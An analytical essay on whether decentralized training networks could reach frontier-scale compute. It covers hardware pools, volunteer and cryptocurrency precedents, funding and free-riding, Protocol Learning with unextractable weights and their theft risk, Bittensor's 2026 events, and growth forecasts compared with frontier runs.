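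Finally, some available chips may not suit the run. An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed, so a server can add a lot to the total but have too little memory or too slow a connection. The arrangement behind the middle estimate needs 20 clusters of about 13,500 B200s each, with 100 Gb/s links between them. INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B all used Nvidia hardware, which makes up about two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Google's and Amazon's chips would also need separate versions of the training software.

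Older chips could supply a decentralized project, but they are a small part of the total stock because sales have grown so quickly. The stock tripled during 2025, from about 6.7 million to 20 million H100-equivalents, and chips sold before 2025 make up only about 15% of the late-2026 stock. Epoch AI found that developers typically stop using a leading chip for frontier models about 3.9 years after its release, though it remains in wide use for other work. The H100 came out in 2022, so it is reaching that age now.

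### How much gaming cards would add

Nobody tracks gaming cards as closely as Epoch AI tracks AI chips, so any total is a rough estimate. Steam, the largest store for PC games, has about 130 million monthly users. A typical mid-range card can do perhaps 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about 3% of an H100's speed. If every Steam user had one, the cards together would match about 4 million H100s, less than a tenth of the computing power of the dedicated AI chips.

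Few of those cards have the 24 GB of memory that Pluralis-8B required. Assume that 3 million do, a little over 2% of Steam users, and that they average 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, since the group includes both old RTX 3090s and new RTX 5090s. Their combined speed would be:

3 million × 1.4 × 10^14 ≈ 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 420,000 H100s

The next table shows the share of each pool that a 100-day frontier-scale run would need. It uses the middle efficiency estimate for AI chips. For gaming cards, it assumes 20% utilization and 72% of learning retained, as in the cost comparison.

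| Hardware in late 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share the run would need |
|---|---|---|
| All dedicated AI chips | 45 million | 1.4% |
| AI chips outside the five largest owners | 13 million | 5% |
| AI chips sold before 2025 | 6.7 million | 9% |
| Gaming cards with at least 24 GB | 0.4 million | 190% |

Even if every suitable gaming card in the world ran continuously, the run would get only about halfway to 10^27 useful FLOP in 100 days. The card count could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but a volunteer swarm would recruit far less than half of all owners. Pooled data-center servers are more promising, because gathering 5% of the chips outside the largest companies would be difficult but not impossible.

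### What goodwill has gathered

Past projects give some idea of how much hardware people will contribute. The University of California, Berkeley launched SETI@home, a search for extraterrestrial signals, in 1999 and rewarded volunteers only with points and a place in the rankings. More than 5 million people signed up before the project stopped sending out work in March 2020, which suggests that goodwill can sustain a project for two decades.

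But most of those people did not stay for decades. The SETI@home team also built BOINC, a program that lets volunteers choose among many scientific projects. In late 2021, BOINC had about 34,000 active participants and an average speed of about 20 petaFLOP/s (2 × 10^16 FLOP/s), which is the theoretical peak speed of 20 H100s.

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move to help researchers find drugs, attracted far more hardware. Volunteers rushed to join in early 2020, when the project began studying the virus that causes COVID-19. Epoch AI gives its peak speed as 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Running at that speed for 100 days would give:

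2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about the size of the GPT-4 run, and Epoch AI uses it as a low estimate of what a decentralized network could gather. However, the calculation assumes the peak would last for 100 days and that spreading the run across the network would not reduce learning. If the run kept 72% of its learning, the total would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 26% it would be about 5 × 10^24. Folding@home's surge also faded with the emergency that caused it, and within a few years the project had lost more than 90% of its peak speed.

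Because chips have improved since 2020, about 2,500 H100s now match Folding@home's peak that year on paper. They would need only about 3 megawatts, well below the size at which satellites reliably find a data center. The comparison is slightly unfair to Folding@home, because protein simulations need more precise arithmetic than AI training, and some of its graphics cards would have been several times faster at the less precise kind. A volunteer network as popular as Folding@home would have better cards today, but its organizers would still have to persuade as many owners that training an AI model deserved the same effort as fighting a pandemic.

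The work was also much easier to distribute than training. A Folding@home volunteer downloaded a small piece of a simulation, worked on it alone for hours or days, and sent back the result. If the volunteer switched off the computer, the project gave that piece to somebody else. SETI@home's radio recordings were just as easy to divide. These projects show how many people might offer a computer, but training needs much closer coordination, so a training run could use only the computers that had enough memory and a fast connection and that stayed online.

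### What payment has gathered

Cryptocurrency networks have attracted much more hardware by paying for it. Bitcoin miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses until one meets a condition set by the network. The first miner to find such a guess receives new bitcoins and transaction fees. Since April 2024, miners have earned about 450 new coins a day. At a price of $80,000 a coin, that would be about $13 billion a year.

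Epoch AI estimates that it would cost about $30 billion to build the network's equipment and sites. The figure comes from IREN, a mining company that told investors in 2024 that it cost $30 million to add one exahash per second, or 10^18 guesses per second. About $19 million of that went on machines and the rest on buildings and power equipment. The whole network was making about 943 exahashes per second, so:

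943 × $30 million ≈ $28 billion

Epoch AI says this sum, if spent on AI instead, would pay for a site of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Figures for Anthropic and Amazon's 1.1-gigawatt data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, support this estimate. Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $35 billion, for about 700,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $30 billion would buy 600,000. Running them for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic, at 30% of their maximum speed, would give 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

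A decentralized network would get less from the same chips, almost exactly 10^27 useful FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic with the middle estimate's useful share of 19%. A network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin could therefore complete one frontier-scale run by late-2026 standards, with little compute to spare.

This comparison is about money, because Bitcoin mining hardware is useless for AI. Its chips can calculate only one formula, so they cannot multiply the tables of numbers that make up a model. A training network would have to persuade investors to buy new equipment. The mining sites are more useful because they already have large power connections, but miners can rent them to the leading AI companies instead. IREN signed a $9.7 billion contract in 2025 to provide Microsoft with AI computing.

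Paying people to mine Bitcoin is also easier than paying them to train a model. The network can check a winning guess almost instantly, but a training update is far harder to check. If half the miners leave, the network makes the guessing easier within a few weeks and continues as before, whereas a training run that loses half its chips takes about twice as long. Above all, Bitcoin pays miners whether or not their guesses are useful to anyone, while to produce a good model, a training network has to reward only work that helps.

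Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, is a closer precedent for gaming cards. Its miners used ordinary graphics cards until mining ended in 2022. In 2021 the miners earned roughly $18 billion, more than twice the estimated rent for a frontier-scale run on B200s. Shortly before mining ended, the network made about 900 trillion guesses per second. An RTX 3060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card, made about 60 million, so the network equaled about 15 million of these cards. At 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, they would match about 450,000 H100s on paper, or about 180 times Folding@home's peak. Many of the miners' cards were older AMD cards that would have trained models much more slowly.

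In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system in which people deposit coins instead of running graphics cards, and payments to miners stopped immediately. Some miners moved to smaller cryptocurrencies, where the sudden competition left little or no profit. Many sold their cards to gamers or switched them off, and a few companies began renting out their better hardware for AI. Ethereum's history is strong evidence that payments can bring millions of graphics cards into a network and that owners withdraw them when the payments stop.

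Most of the cards would also have been unsuitable for training a large model. An RTX 3060 Ti has 8 GB of memory, a third of what Pluralis-8B required. Miners often plugged six or more cards into one cheap computer through slow connectors, with only a few gigabytes of system memory. That was enough for mining, but Pluralis-8B needed 80 GB of system memory per machine.

The table puts these networks on the same scale.

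| | What participants received | Size | Approximate equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOINC, late 2021 | Points | 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 20 |
| Covenant-72B | Cryptocurrency | About 195 B200s | 440 |
| Folding@home, 2020 peak | Points | 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 2,500 |
| Ethereum, 2022 | Cryptocurrency | About 15 million mid-range cards | 450,000 |
| Bitcoin | Cryptocurrency | $30 billion of equipment and sites | 600,000 for the same money |

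Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that the largest decentralized training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times bigger. The low end makes sense only if the starting point is about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the speed implied by Covenant-72B's own records. Folding@home's peak was 30 times that speed, but less than three times the 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s that Epoch's article gives for Covenant's network. The range is wide because Folding@home relied on volunteers, while Bitcoin pays its participants. No volunteer project has come near the high end, so a network would probably need payments on the scale of Bitcoin's or Ethereum's to reach it.

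### Checking a claim about home PCs

In June 2026, a viral post claimed that home PCs in the United States could supply 1.25 to 2.5 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s), but it wrongly equated this with 1 to 2 million H100s. The upper estimate of 2.5 exaFLOP/s is close to Folding@home's peak.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, one H100 can do 1,979 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic it does half as much, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. One exaFLOP/s therefore equals about 1,000 H100s:

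1.25 × 10^18 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 1,260 H100s

2.5 × 10^18 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 2,530 H100s

A million H100s deliver about 1,000 exaFLOP/s and two million about 2,000, so the post overstated the home PCs' strength roughly 800-fold.

If a fifth of Steam's users live in the United States, the country has about 26 million gaming PCs, of which 600,000 have a 24 GB card. The table estimates how much American home PCs could provide, starting with an upper limit and then adding realistic restrictions.

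| | Every US gaming PC, all day | Every US PC with a 24 GB card, all day | 5% of those PCs, 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs taking part | 26 million | 600,000 | 30,000 |
| Maximum speed of each (FLOP/s) | 3 × 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Average combined speed (exaFLOP/s) | 780 | 84 | 1.75 |
| Equivalent in H100s | 790,000 | 85,000 | 1,800 |

Even the upper limit falls short of a million H100s. The last column is the most realistic, though its 30,000 participants may still be optimistic, since BOINC had about that many worldwide. That column's speed of 1.75 exaFLOP/s is in the middle of the post's range, so the post's estimate of home computing power was reasonable, although its comparison was not.

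If those 30,000 PCs ran at 20% utilization and kept 72% of their learning, they would deliver about 2.2 × 10^24 useful FLOP in 100 days. That is more than four times Covenant-72B's total, but only about 1/460 of frontier scale.

Limited hours could reduce this total much further. If a PC had to repeat Pluralis-8B's seven-hour catch-up every evening, only three of its ten hours would count, and the total would fall to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A better method of rejoining could recover most of the lost time. But even with no time lost, reaching 10^27 useful FLOP at ten hours a day would take about 14 million PCs with 24 GB cards, probably more than four times as many as there are in the world.

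## Asking who would pay for a frontier-scale run and who would control it

Renting the 270,000 B200s in the middle estimate for 100 days would cost about $6.2 billion. Whoever paid, or lent hardware worth that much, would normally want something in return. But if the project releases its finished model for anyone to download, it faces the free-rider problem, because contributors gain no more than people who gave nothing.

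### Volunteers

Free riding is hardest to prevent among volunteers. Under the cost assumptions used earlier, a frontier-scale run would take about 3.8 million RTX 5090s for 100 days, and each owner would spend about $300 on electricity. An owner who stayed out would save the $300 and delay the model by about two seconds, and could still download it.

Some people contribute anyway, for the cause or for the fun of taking part. Pluralis-8B had a public dashboard that showed each contributor's score and rank. Avraham and colleagues found that the machines admitted to the run had typically spent 5.8 hours requesting a place, and about half later returned for another stint. But the run had only 60 places at a time, so this enthusiasm is weak evidence of how millions of owners would behave. Long (2024), who founded Pluralis, concludes in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off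 Problem* that volunteers alone cannot match the companies. Long points out that the H100s Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 were more than a hundred times as powerful as Folding@home at its peak.

### Token networks

A token network can pay contributors before the model earns anything because token buyers provide the subsidy. Bittensor, the network behind Covenant-72B, pays far too little for a frontier-scale run. Weiss (2025), writing in Fortune, reports that its supply of new tokens halved in December 2025, as planned. The network now issues about 3,600 tokens a day. EconoTimes' *Bittensor (TAO) Near $153 as Price Stays Below Four Moving Averages* (2026) gives the price in early December 2026. At that price, 100 days of new tokens are worth about $55 million. Bittensor also divides these tokens among many projects, most of which do not train large models.

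The startups have little money of their own. Pluralis raised $7.6 million in its first funding rounds, according to Fortune (2025). Gensyn has raised over $50 million, according to *2026-Q1 Portfolio News* (2026) from its investor Entrepreneur First. The table shows what these sums would rent at $9.52 per chip-hour.

| | Money | B200s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis's first funding rounds | $7.6 million | 330 |
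| Gensyn's funding | Over $50 million | 2,200 |
| All new Bittensor tokens for 100 days | $55 million | 2,400 |
| Frontier-scale run, middle estimate | $6.2 billion | 270,000 |

A much more popular token could close the gap, since the new coins Bitcoin issues each year are worth about 65 times as much as Bittensor's. But a token that pays for computing gives an advantage to whoever can supply it most cheaply. Long expects this competition to influence where contributors put their hardware, and it would probably favor large sites with cheap power, as it has in Bitcoin mining.

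### Smaller companies, governments and frontier companies

Twenty smaller companies, each with a large cluster, could together train a model that none of them could afford alone. They could use ordinary contracts to keep the weights private and share the income, so they would need neither a token nor new cryptography. But if they had to rent the hardware, a single cluster would cost about $3.4 billion, compared with $6.2 billion for a distributed run. Spreading the run makes sense only if they already have scattered servers or cannot rent 147,000 chips in one place.

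Free riding matters less to a government, because it may be willing to pay for something the public can use for free. A group of governments could also gain a model that no foreign company controls, and each could keep its machines on its own territory. However, scientists already use most public supercomputers, and a shared site would need fewer chips than a distributed run. Using one site also has a precedent in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. More than 1,000 researchers from many countries built it in 2022, but they trained it on a single French public supercomputer.

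Frontier companies have the most money and no free-rider problem, since they own or lease their machines and can sell access to the result. Spreading a run across sites would let them draw power from several places, but they have little reason to admit outsiders, who might learn their methods or copy their weights. They are therefore the most likely sponsors of a geographically spread frontier run, which would link company data centers and leave those companies in control.

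### Protocol Learning

Long proposes Protocol Learning to solve the free-rider problem. Contributors would receive a share of the model in proportion to the computing they supplied. The model would stay divided among their machines, which would run it together for paying customers, and the contributors would share the income. Long argues that companies cannot keep giving away models that cost billions to train, and that open release will therefore only delay an oligopoly.

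The plan depends on no one having a complete copy of the model's weights. Long acknowledges that a data center could run the finished model more cheaply than the network could, so anyone with a complete copy could undercut the people who had paid for it. The network would also be slow. Petals, an earlier volunteer system, ran a 70-billion-parameter model at up to 6 tokens per second. At that speed, a 10,000-token answer would take about 28 minutes.

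Pipeline parallelism gives each machine only one stage of the model, but a thief could still collect every stage by repeatedly copying one, leaving, and rejoining under another name. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to keep changing the stages so that copies taken at different times do not fit together.

For example, suppose one stage multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies by 3, for a total of 6. The network picks a random number, say 5, then multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it. The stages are now 10 and 0.6, which still give 6. If the next random number is 4, they become 40 and 0.15. A thief who combines the old first stage with the new second stage gets 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 instead of 6, so the combination is useless.

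A real model uses a large matrix in place of each random number, and the matrix's inverse cancels it. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model in the tests, the matrix has about 4.2 million entries. The machines delete it after changing their weights. However, they know the latest change, which would let a thief match copies from consecutive versions, so anyone who rejoins has to wait for two changes.

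### What the tests of unextractable models show

In these tests, 10,000 changes barely affected the predictions of two small models, provided the machines kept high-precision copies of the weights. Without those copies, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. Long and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models of three sizes, and the final loss was within 0.01 of the loss from ordinary training. The changes added 1.6% to the training time.

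The team then simulated the theft by joining mismatched pieces of a 1-billion-parameter model and retraining the result until it worked. This took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch, so stealing the pieces would save a thief at most 40%. That is good evidence against this particular attack, but a cleverer one could need less compute.

All the tests ran on single machines, with models far smaller than frontier models. The training tests also used the Muon optimizer, which is compatible with the changes, while Pluralis-8B used AdamW. The method does not stop customers from training an imitation on the model's answers, a problem that companies also have.

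A more serious weakness is the assumption that a thief never holds every stage at the same time. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of a successful theft as:

chance ≈ (T − 2) × (3pR)^S

Here T is the number of changes, p is the thief's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each stage, and S is the number of stages. With 20 stages, 10 copies of each, and a thief who controls 1% of the machines, the chance over a million changes is roughly 1 in 30,000. But the formula holds only when 3pR is well below 1, and a large run on servers would probably fail to meet that condition.

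The trillion-parameter run described earlier would have 13 stages with about 270 servers each. If the network assigned servers to stages at random, a thief with 60 servers, or 1.7% of the total, would have about a 90% chance of holding every stage of the model at once. Renting those servers would cost about $110,000 a day, far less than the nearly $900 million cost of the run.

The network could reduce this risk by dividing the model into more stages, which would slow training, or by confining each participant to one stage. Confining participants works only if someone can detect when one participant is posing as 60. Pluralis has a gatekeeper that could try to do this, but relying on it would give a central authority control of a system meant to operate without one.

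Pluralis could have assembled the whole Pluralis-8B model, because it ran machines in all seven stages and those machines saved copies of every stage. Avraham and colleagues nonetheless write that no single party ever possesses the complete weights. The run therefore did not test whether contributors can prevent everyone, including the organizer, from obtaining a complete model. If ownership had been divided according to computing power, Pluralis would have held about 56% of the model.

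### Whether decentralized training would spread power

Supporters think the benefits justify these difficulties. Long warns, for example, that if most students learn from AI tutors built on a few companies' models, those companies can influence what a generation believes, including whether oligopolies are bad. With Protocol Learning, the training data and methods would be public, many owners would have to agree to changes to the model, and citizens of small countries could own part of a frontier model. Long also expects pooled hardware to surpass any single company's, so developers would gain more by cooperating than by racing.

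Gensyn puts more weight on giving model developers an alternative to the large suppliers. Jake Brukhman, founder of the investment firm CoinFund, is another prominent supporter. All three have money at stake, since Long and Gensyn are building these networks and CoinFund co-led Pluralis's first funding rounds.

Shared ownership is the strongest part of their case. A company can withdraw a model or change its behavior overnight, and that would be much harder with hundreds of independent owners. (The same feature would make a dangerous model hard to shut down.)

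Skeptics reply that even if training is decentralized, the money and hardware it needs remain concentrated. Renting the server each Covenant-72B participant needed would cost about $180,000 for 100 days, which rules out most individuals, although Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, describes the machines as "commodity hardware". Much of the rent would go to large cloud companies, which could refuse to supply a run they disliked.

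Money, data and researchers would remain concentrated too. A network would have to pay for the experiments and data behind a final training run or do without them. Long accepts that participants with more compute would have more influence. Today's largest hardware owners could therefore become Protocol Learning's largest shareholders.

The promised transparency would also be limited. Long and colleagues acknowledge that unextractable weights would prevent the inspections that some safety evaluations require. The owners would know how they had trained the model but could not examine its weights to check the result.

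On balance, decentralized training could spread ownership of a finished model, which would be a real change, but it would do much less to spread control over the chips. How widely ownership spread would depend on the rules for dividing shares and on who could change those rules.

### What happened to the networks in 2026

Bittensor's year shows how much a network can depend on one team. Unchained credits Covenant-72B with a 90% rise in March in the price of TAO, Bittensor's token. When Covenant AI announced on April 9 that it was leaving, the price fell from $338 to $285 in two hours, according to The Block. Astrid Intelligence, a London company, said that a departing "prominent subnet operator", presumably Covenant, then sold much of its holdings (Alliance News, *IN BRIEF*, 2026).

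TAO traded at about $153 in early December, 55% less than just before the announcement. Many things move cryptocurrency prices, so Covenant's exit cannot explain the whole fall. The same payment in tokens now covers less than half as much server rent.

The dispute over control extended beyond the suspended payments to network upgrades. Three people had to manage approvals for upgrades, and Covenant's founder alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three. Unchained reports that the site Tao Papers, citing whistleblowers, claimed that 38 of 41 upgrades came from infrastructure under Steeves's control. If that is accurate, one person could decide how the network worked even if thousands of people owned the token.

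Covenant said it would continue its training work elsewhere. Some people connected to Templar, its training project on Bittensor, moved toward OpenAgents, a rival network, according to OpenAgents' own newsletter, *OAPN #3*. Teutonic, a project with Steeves as one of its leaders, took Covenant's place on Bittensor. TAO Daily, a Bittensor news site, reported that Teutonic planned a 1-billion-parameter model in the first week, a 30-billion-parameter model in a month and eventually a trillion-parameter model.

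After 70 days, Teutonic had a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* explains that participants competed instead of training together. Each took the current best model, trained it further on their own hardware and submitted the result to challenge it. The new version replaced the current best if its error was clearly lower on the same text. Of 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded.

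The model scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, and averaged 62.3% across 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6%. That is impressive for a model about an eighth the size. However, Dendrite Holdings does not identify the 12 datasets or say whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions, so it is hard to tell how much the competition contributed to these scores.

Teutonic's approach avoids slow links but gives up the main advantage of decentralized training, pooling hardware. Nine in ten challenges failed, and the computing behind them did not improve the final model. Each participant must also be able to train the whole model alone, which at a trillion parameters would take at least 11 servers. Teutonic has since set up a model with 110 billion parameters, but the starting version it published had random weights.

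Other companies have also shifted their attention. In early 2026 Gensyn launched Delphi, a marketplace where people back the AI models they expect to do best on benchmarks. Pluralis, by contrast, completed its largest public run. Prime Intellect, which had trained INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 across the internet, used 512 H200s in a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025. INTELLECT-3 started from another company's pretrained model and relied heavily on reinforcement learning, the part of training that tolerates slow links best. Prime Intellect's return to one cluster therefore suggests that even a pioneer of decentralized training prefers a data center when it can get enough chips in one.

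## Forecasting whether decentralized runs catch up

A network that gathered enough hardware for 10^27 FLOP would match the frontier only if the companies had not moved on by then. How long it takes to catch up depends on the size of the gap and how fast each side grows:

t = ln(gap) ÷ (ln g_d − ln g_f)

Here t is the time in years, the gap is the frontier run's compute divided by the decentralized run's, and g_d and g_f are the factors by which decentralized and frontier runs grow each year. The natural logarithm, ln, turns repeated multiplication into addition, so dividing gives the number of years. If decentralized runs grow 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, the gap shrinks to a quarter every year. A gap of 2,000 becomes 500 after one year, 125 after two and about 2 after five. If decentralized runs grow no faster than frontier runs, the gap never closes.

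### Epoch AI's forecast

In its December 2025 article, Epoch AI found that compute for decentralized runs had risen 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute for frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale decentralized training is technically feasible, but that developers are unlikely to gather enough compute for it this decade.

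The five and a half years don't quite follow from the article's own gap of 1,000:

ln 1,000 ÷ (ln 20 − ln 5) = 6.9 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 5.0 years

At the same growth rates, the roughly 2,000-fold gap in late 2026 would take five and a half years to close, bringing the two sides level in mid-2032. Epoch AI's 90% range for frontier growth, four- to sixfold a year, changes the wait to between 4.7 and 6.3 years. Matching the frontier in useful FLOP would take about three months longer at the middle estimate of lost learning and a year longer at the low one.

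It is much harder to believe that 20-fold growth could last that long. By mid-2032 the frontier run would take about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, 140 times as much as the run in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. The world's stock of AI chips recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so a network growing 20-fold would have to increase its share of the stock nearly eightfold every year. Covenant-72B used about one in every 100,000 of the world's H100-equivalents. After five and a half years of such growth, a run of the same length and efficiency would need roughly three-quarters of all the AI chips in the world.

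### Whether decentralized runs still grow 20-fold a year

The 600,000-fold rise starts from tiny runs. Dividing the largest figure in Epoch AI's article, 6 × 10^23 FLOP, by 600,000 gives 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% utilization would finish in about 40 minutes. At the same utilization, a server with eight B200s could do a run a thousand times larger in less than two days. But a run a thousand times larger than Covenant-72B would cost billions of dollars.

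More recent runs give a much lower growth rate. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10^22 FLOP in November 2024, and Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, used 4.8 × 10^23. That is an eightfold increase in 16 months:

8^(12/16) ≈ 4.8 times a year

The result depends on whether runs are dated by launch or by publication. Covenant AI launched its run on September 12, 2025, 11 months after INTELLECT-1 began, so launch dates give a growth rate of almost tenfold a year. Publication dates make a fairer comparison with frontier models, because Epoch AI dates those by publication too. The table uses the current 2,000-fold gap and assumes that frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year.

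| Period measured | Increase | Growth per year | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2020, from Epoch AI | 600,000-fold | 20-fold | 5.5 years |
| INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, by launch | 8-fold in 11 months | 9.7-fold | 11.5 years |
| INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, by publication | 8-fold in 16 months | 4.8-fold | Never |
| INTELLECT-1 to December 2026, with no new record | 8-fold in 25 months | 2.7-fold | Never |

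Two runs are a weak basis for a trend, and 4.8 is so close to 5 that a small error could change the answer from "never". If frontier growth were fourfold, at the low end of Epoch AI's range, decentralized runs would catch up in about 44 years. The last row is somewhat unfair, because records come in jumps and the next jump may be close. But there are other signs of a slowdown. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* described that model as a tenfold scale-up from the company's earlier research, published only about four months before. The next sevenfold increase in parameters, to Covenant-72B, took more than a year. Consilience, which Epoch AI counted among the largest decentralized runs in December 2025, used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so Covenant-72B raised the record by a factor of only 1.7.

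No later run has changed this. If compute had kept growing 20-fold a year after March 2026, the record would have reached about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP by December. Pluralis-8B, which finished in June, used less than a tenth of Covenant-72B's compute.

Another run had more parameters than Covenant-72B but used far less compute. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes the training of a 100-billion-parameter model, which the company Macrocosmos began in mid-2026, and calls it the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet. Macrocosmos stopped after about two days because of the cost, having trained the model on 1.1 billion tokens. This took 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total. The run is evidence that a 16-stage pipeline can work over the internet, since its 48 chips trained at about 65% of the speed they would have reached side by side. But Macrocosmos rented all the chips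 itself, so the run didn't test what happens when strangers' machines join and leave. At the speed it achieved, training the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take seven years.

Conventional methods have already produced a much larger open run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that uses 23 billion parameters for each token and would train on 18 trillion tokens, with pretraining due to finish on December 1. That takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total and more than any network of strangers has used for an open run so far. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lori Huang donated the computing power.

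At the growth rates in Epoch AI's forecast, the gap between decentralized and frontier runs should have shrunk from 1,000-fold in December 2025 to about 250-fold a year later. Instead, it is about 2,000-fold if the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, and still about 1,000-fold if one counts only Grok 4.

Frontier growth also looks slow over such a short period. The largest known run only doubled between Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and Astra in 2026. But companies may not have disclosed larger runs, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts frontier growth at fivefold a year since 2020. The recent record is therefore better evidence that decentralized training is no longer catching up quickly than that it is falling behind.

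### How soon growth would reach a ceiling

Epoch AI also estimated how much room decentralized training has left. Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, it allows for runs with 50 to 5,000 times more compute than those of December 2025, and says that the fast growth could therefore last three to six years. At 20-fold a year, the room would run out much sooner:

ln 50 ÷ ln 20 = 3.9 ÷ 3.0 ≈ 1.3 years

ln 5,000 ÷ ln 20 = 8.5 ÷ 3.0 ≈ 2.8 years

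Epoch AI doesn't show how it got three to six years. One guess is that it used the fourfold rate at which the gap shrinks rather than the 20-fold rate at which the runs grow, since dividing by ln 4 instead of ln 20 gives 2.8 to 6.1 years. Decentralized runs could also keep growing for three to six years if their growth slowed to about fourfold a year, but they would then grow more slowly than frontier runs.

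Decentralized runs would reach either ceiling before they caught up. The gap would narrow from 2,000 to about 330 if they grew to the lower ceiling, or to about 40 if they grew to the higher one, and then widen again. Epoch AI finds that AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the ceilings should rise. With that improvement, growth to the higher ceiling could last 3.3 years and narrow the gap to about 20.

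Epoch AI's two calculations support its conclusion more strongly than the article suggests, because catching up in five and a half years would take a 14-million-fold increase, nearly 3,000 times Epoch AI's higher ceiling.

### Where the forecasters disagree

Ege Erdil and Alexander Long disagree about what happens to communication as models grow. In 2025, Erdil told Transformer that training a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. According to the article, the problem gets harder every year because larger models need to exchange more data. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, from July 2024, Long argues that pipeline parallelism needs relatively less communication as each machine takes on more of the model. Both can be right, because the article's claim applies to training full copies of a model to a fixed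 deadline, while Long's applies to pipelines with wide layers. Covenant-72B was trained on data-center servers, so Erdil's claim about ordinary computers has held up well.

Erdil was less certain about reinforcement learning, and said researchers understood it less well. If most frontier compute moved to reinforcement learning, slow links would matter less, but a decentralized network would still need the chips.

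Long and Epoch AI both rely on Bitcoin but reach opposite conclusions about who can gather more hardware. Long measures the Bitcoin network by its power use, which averaged about 17 gigawatts in 2022. That is roughly 70 times what the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw, so Long infers that decentralized projects can assemble far more computing power than any company. Epoch AI measures the network by its cost, $30 billion, which would pay for only about one gigawatt of AI hardware because AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines. At the price of Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana, 17 gigawatts would cost about $540 billion. For Long's forecast to hold, investors would therefore have to spend 18 times as much on AI training as they did on Bitcoin mining.

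The companies have also grown since Long wrote. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI alone would have about 70% of the power that Long attributed to the whole Bitcoin network.

Long argues that small swarms could earn money by adapting existing models to narrow tasks, then use the same software for larger runs, which would answer the objection that a swarm is worthless until it is huge. This is a plausible way to start, but no network has yet progressed from it to a large pretraining run. Long also argues that higher costs matter little, because customers switch easily to whichever model is best. This argument holds only if the decentralized model is the best one. *The Real Limits of Distributed LLM Training*, from May 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion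 on the assumption that a network of consumer graphics cards trains the same kind of model as a central cluster.

Jake Brukhman and Jack Clark differ on whether past growth will continue. In July, Brukhman (2026) wrote in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* that a decentralized network was training "frontier-scale models" and closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. In terms of compute, the first claim was wrong and the second had no support from the preceding months, since no run had passed Covenant-72B. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed Epoch AI's forecast in January in *Import AI 439*. Asked whether a decentralized run could ever rival a frontier run's compute, he answered "Probably not", but he expected such runs to become much larger and thought each step closer would matter. Decentralized training wouldn't have to catch up for the market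 Clark (2026) later imagined in *ImportAI 449*, where many of the models on people's own devices come from distributed training and proprietary models run in the cloud.

Clark has also made predictions with deadlines. In December 2024, Clark guessed that the first distributed run with 30 billion parameters would appear by April 2025 (Import AI, 2024). When INTELLECT-2 began that April, Clark counted the prediction as confirmed and predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025 (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 409*). Covenant-72B started in time, though its results came out three months after the deadline. This is a good record on model size, but INTELLECT-2 only refined an existing model, and Orion-100B shows that a run with many parameters can use very little compute.

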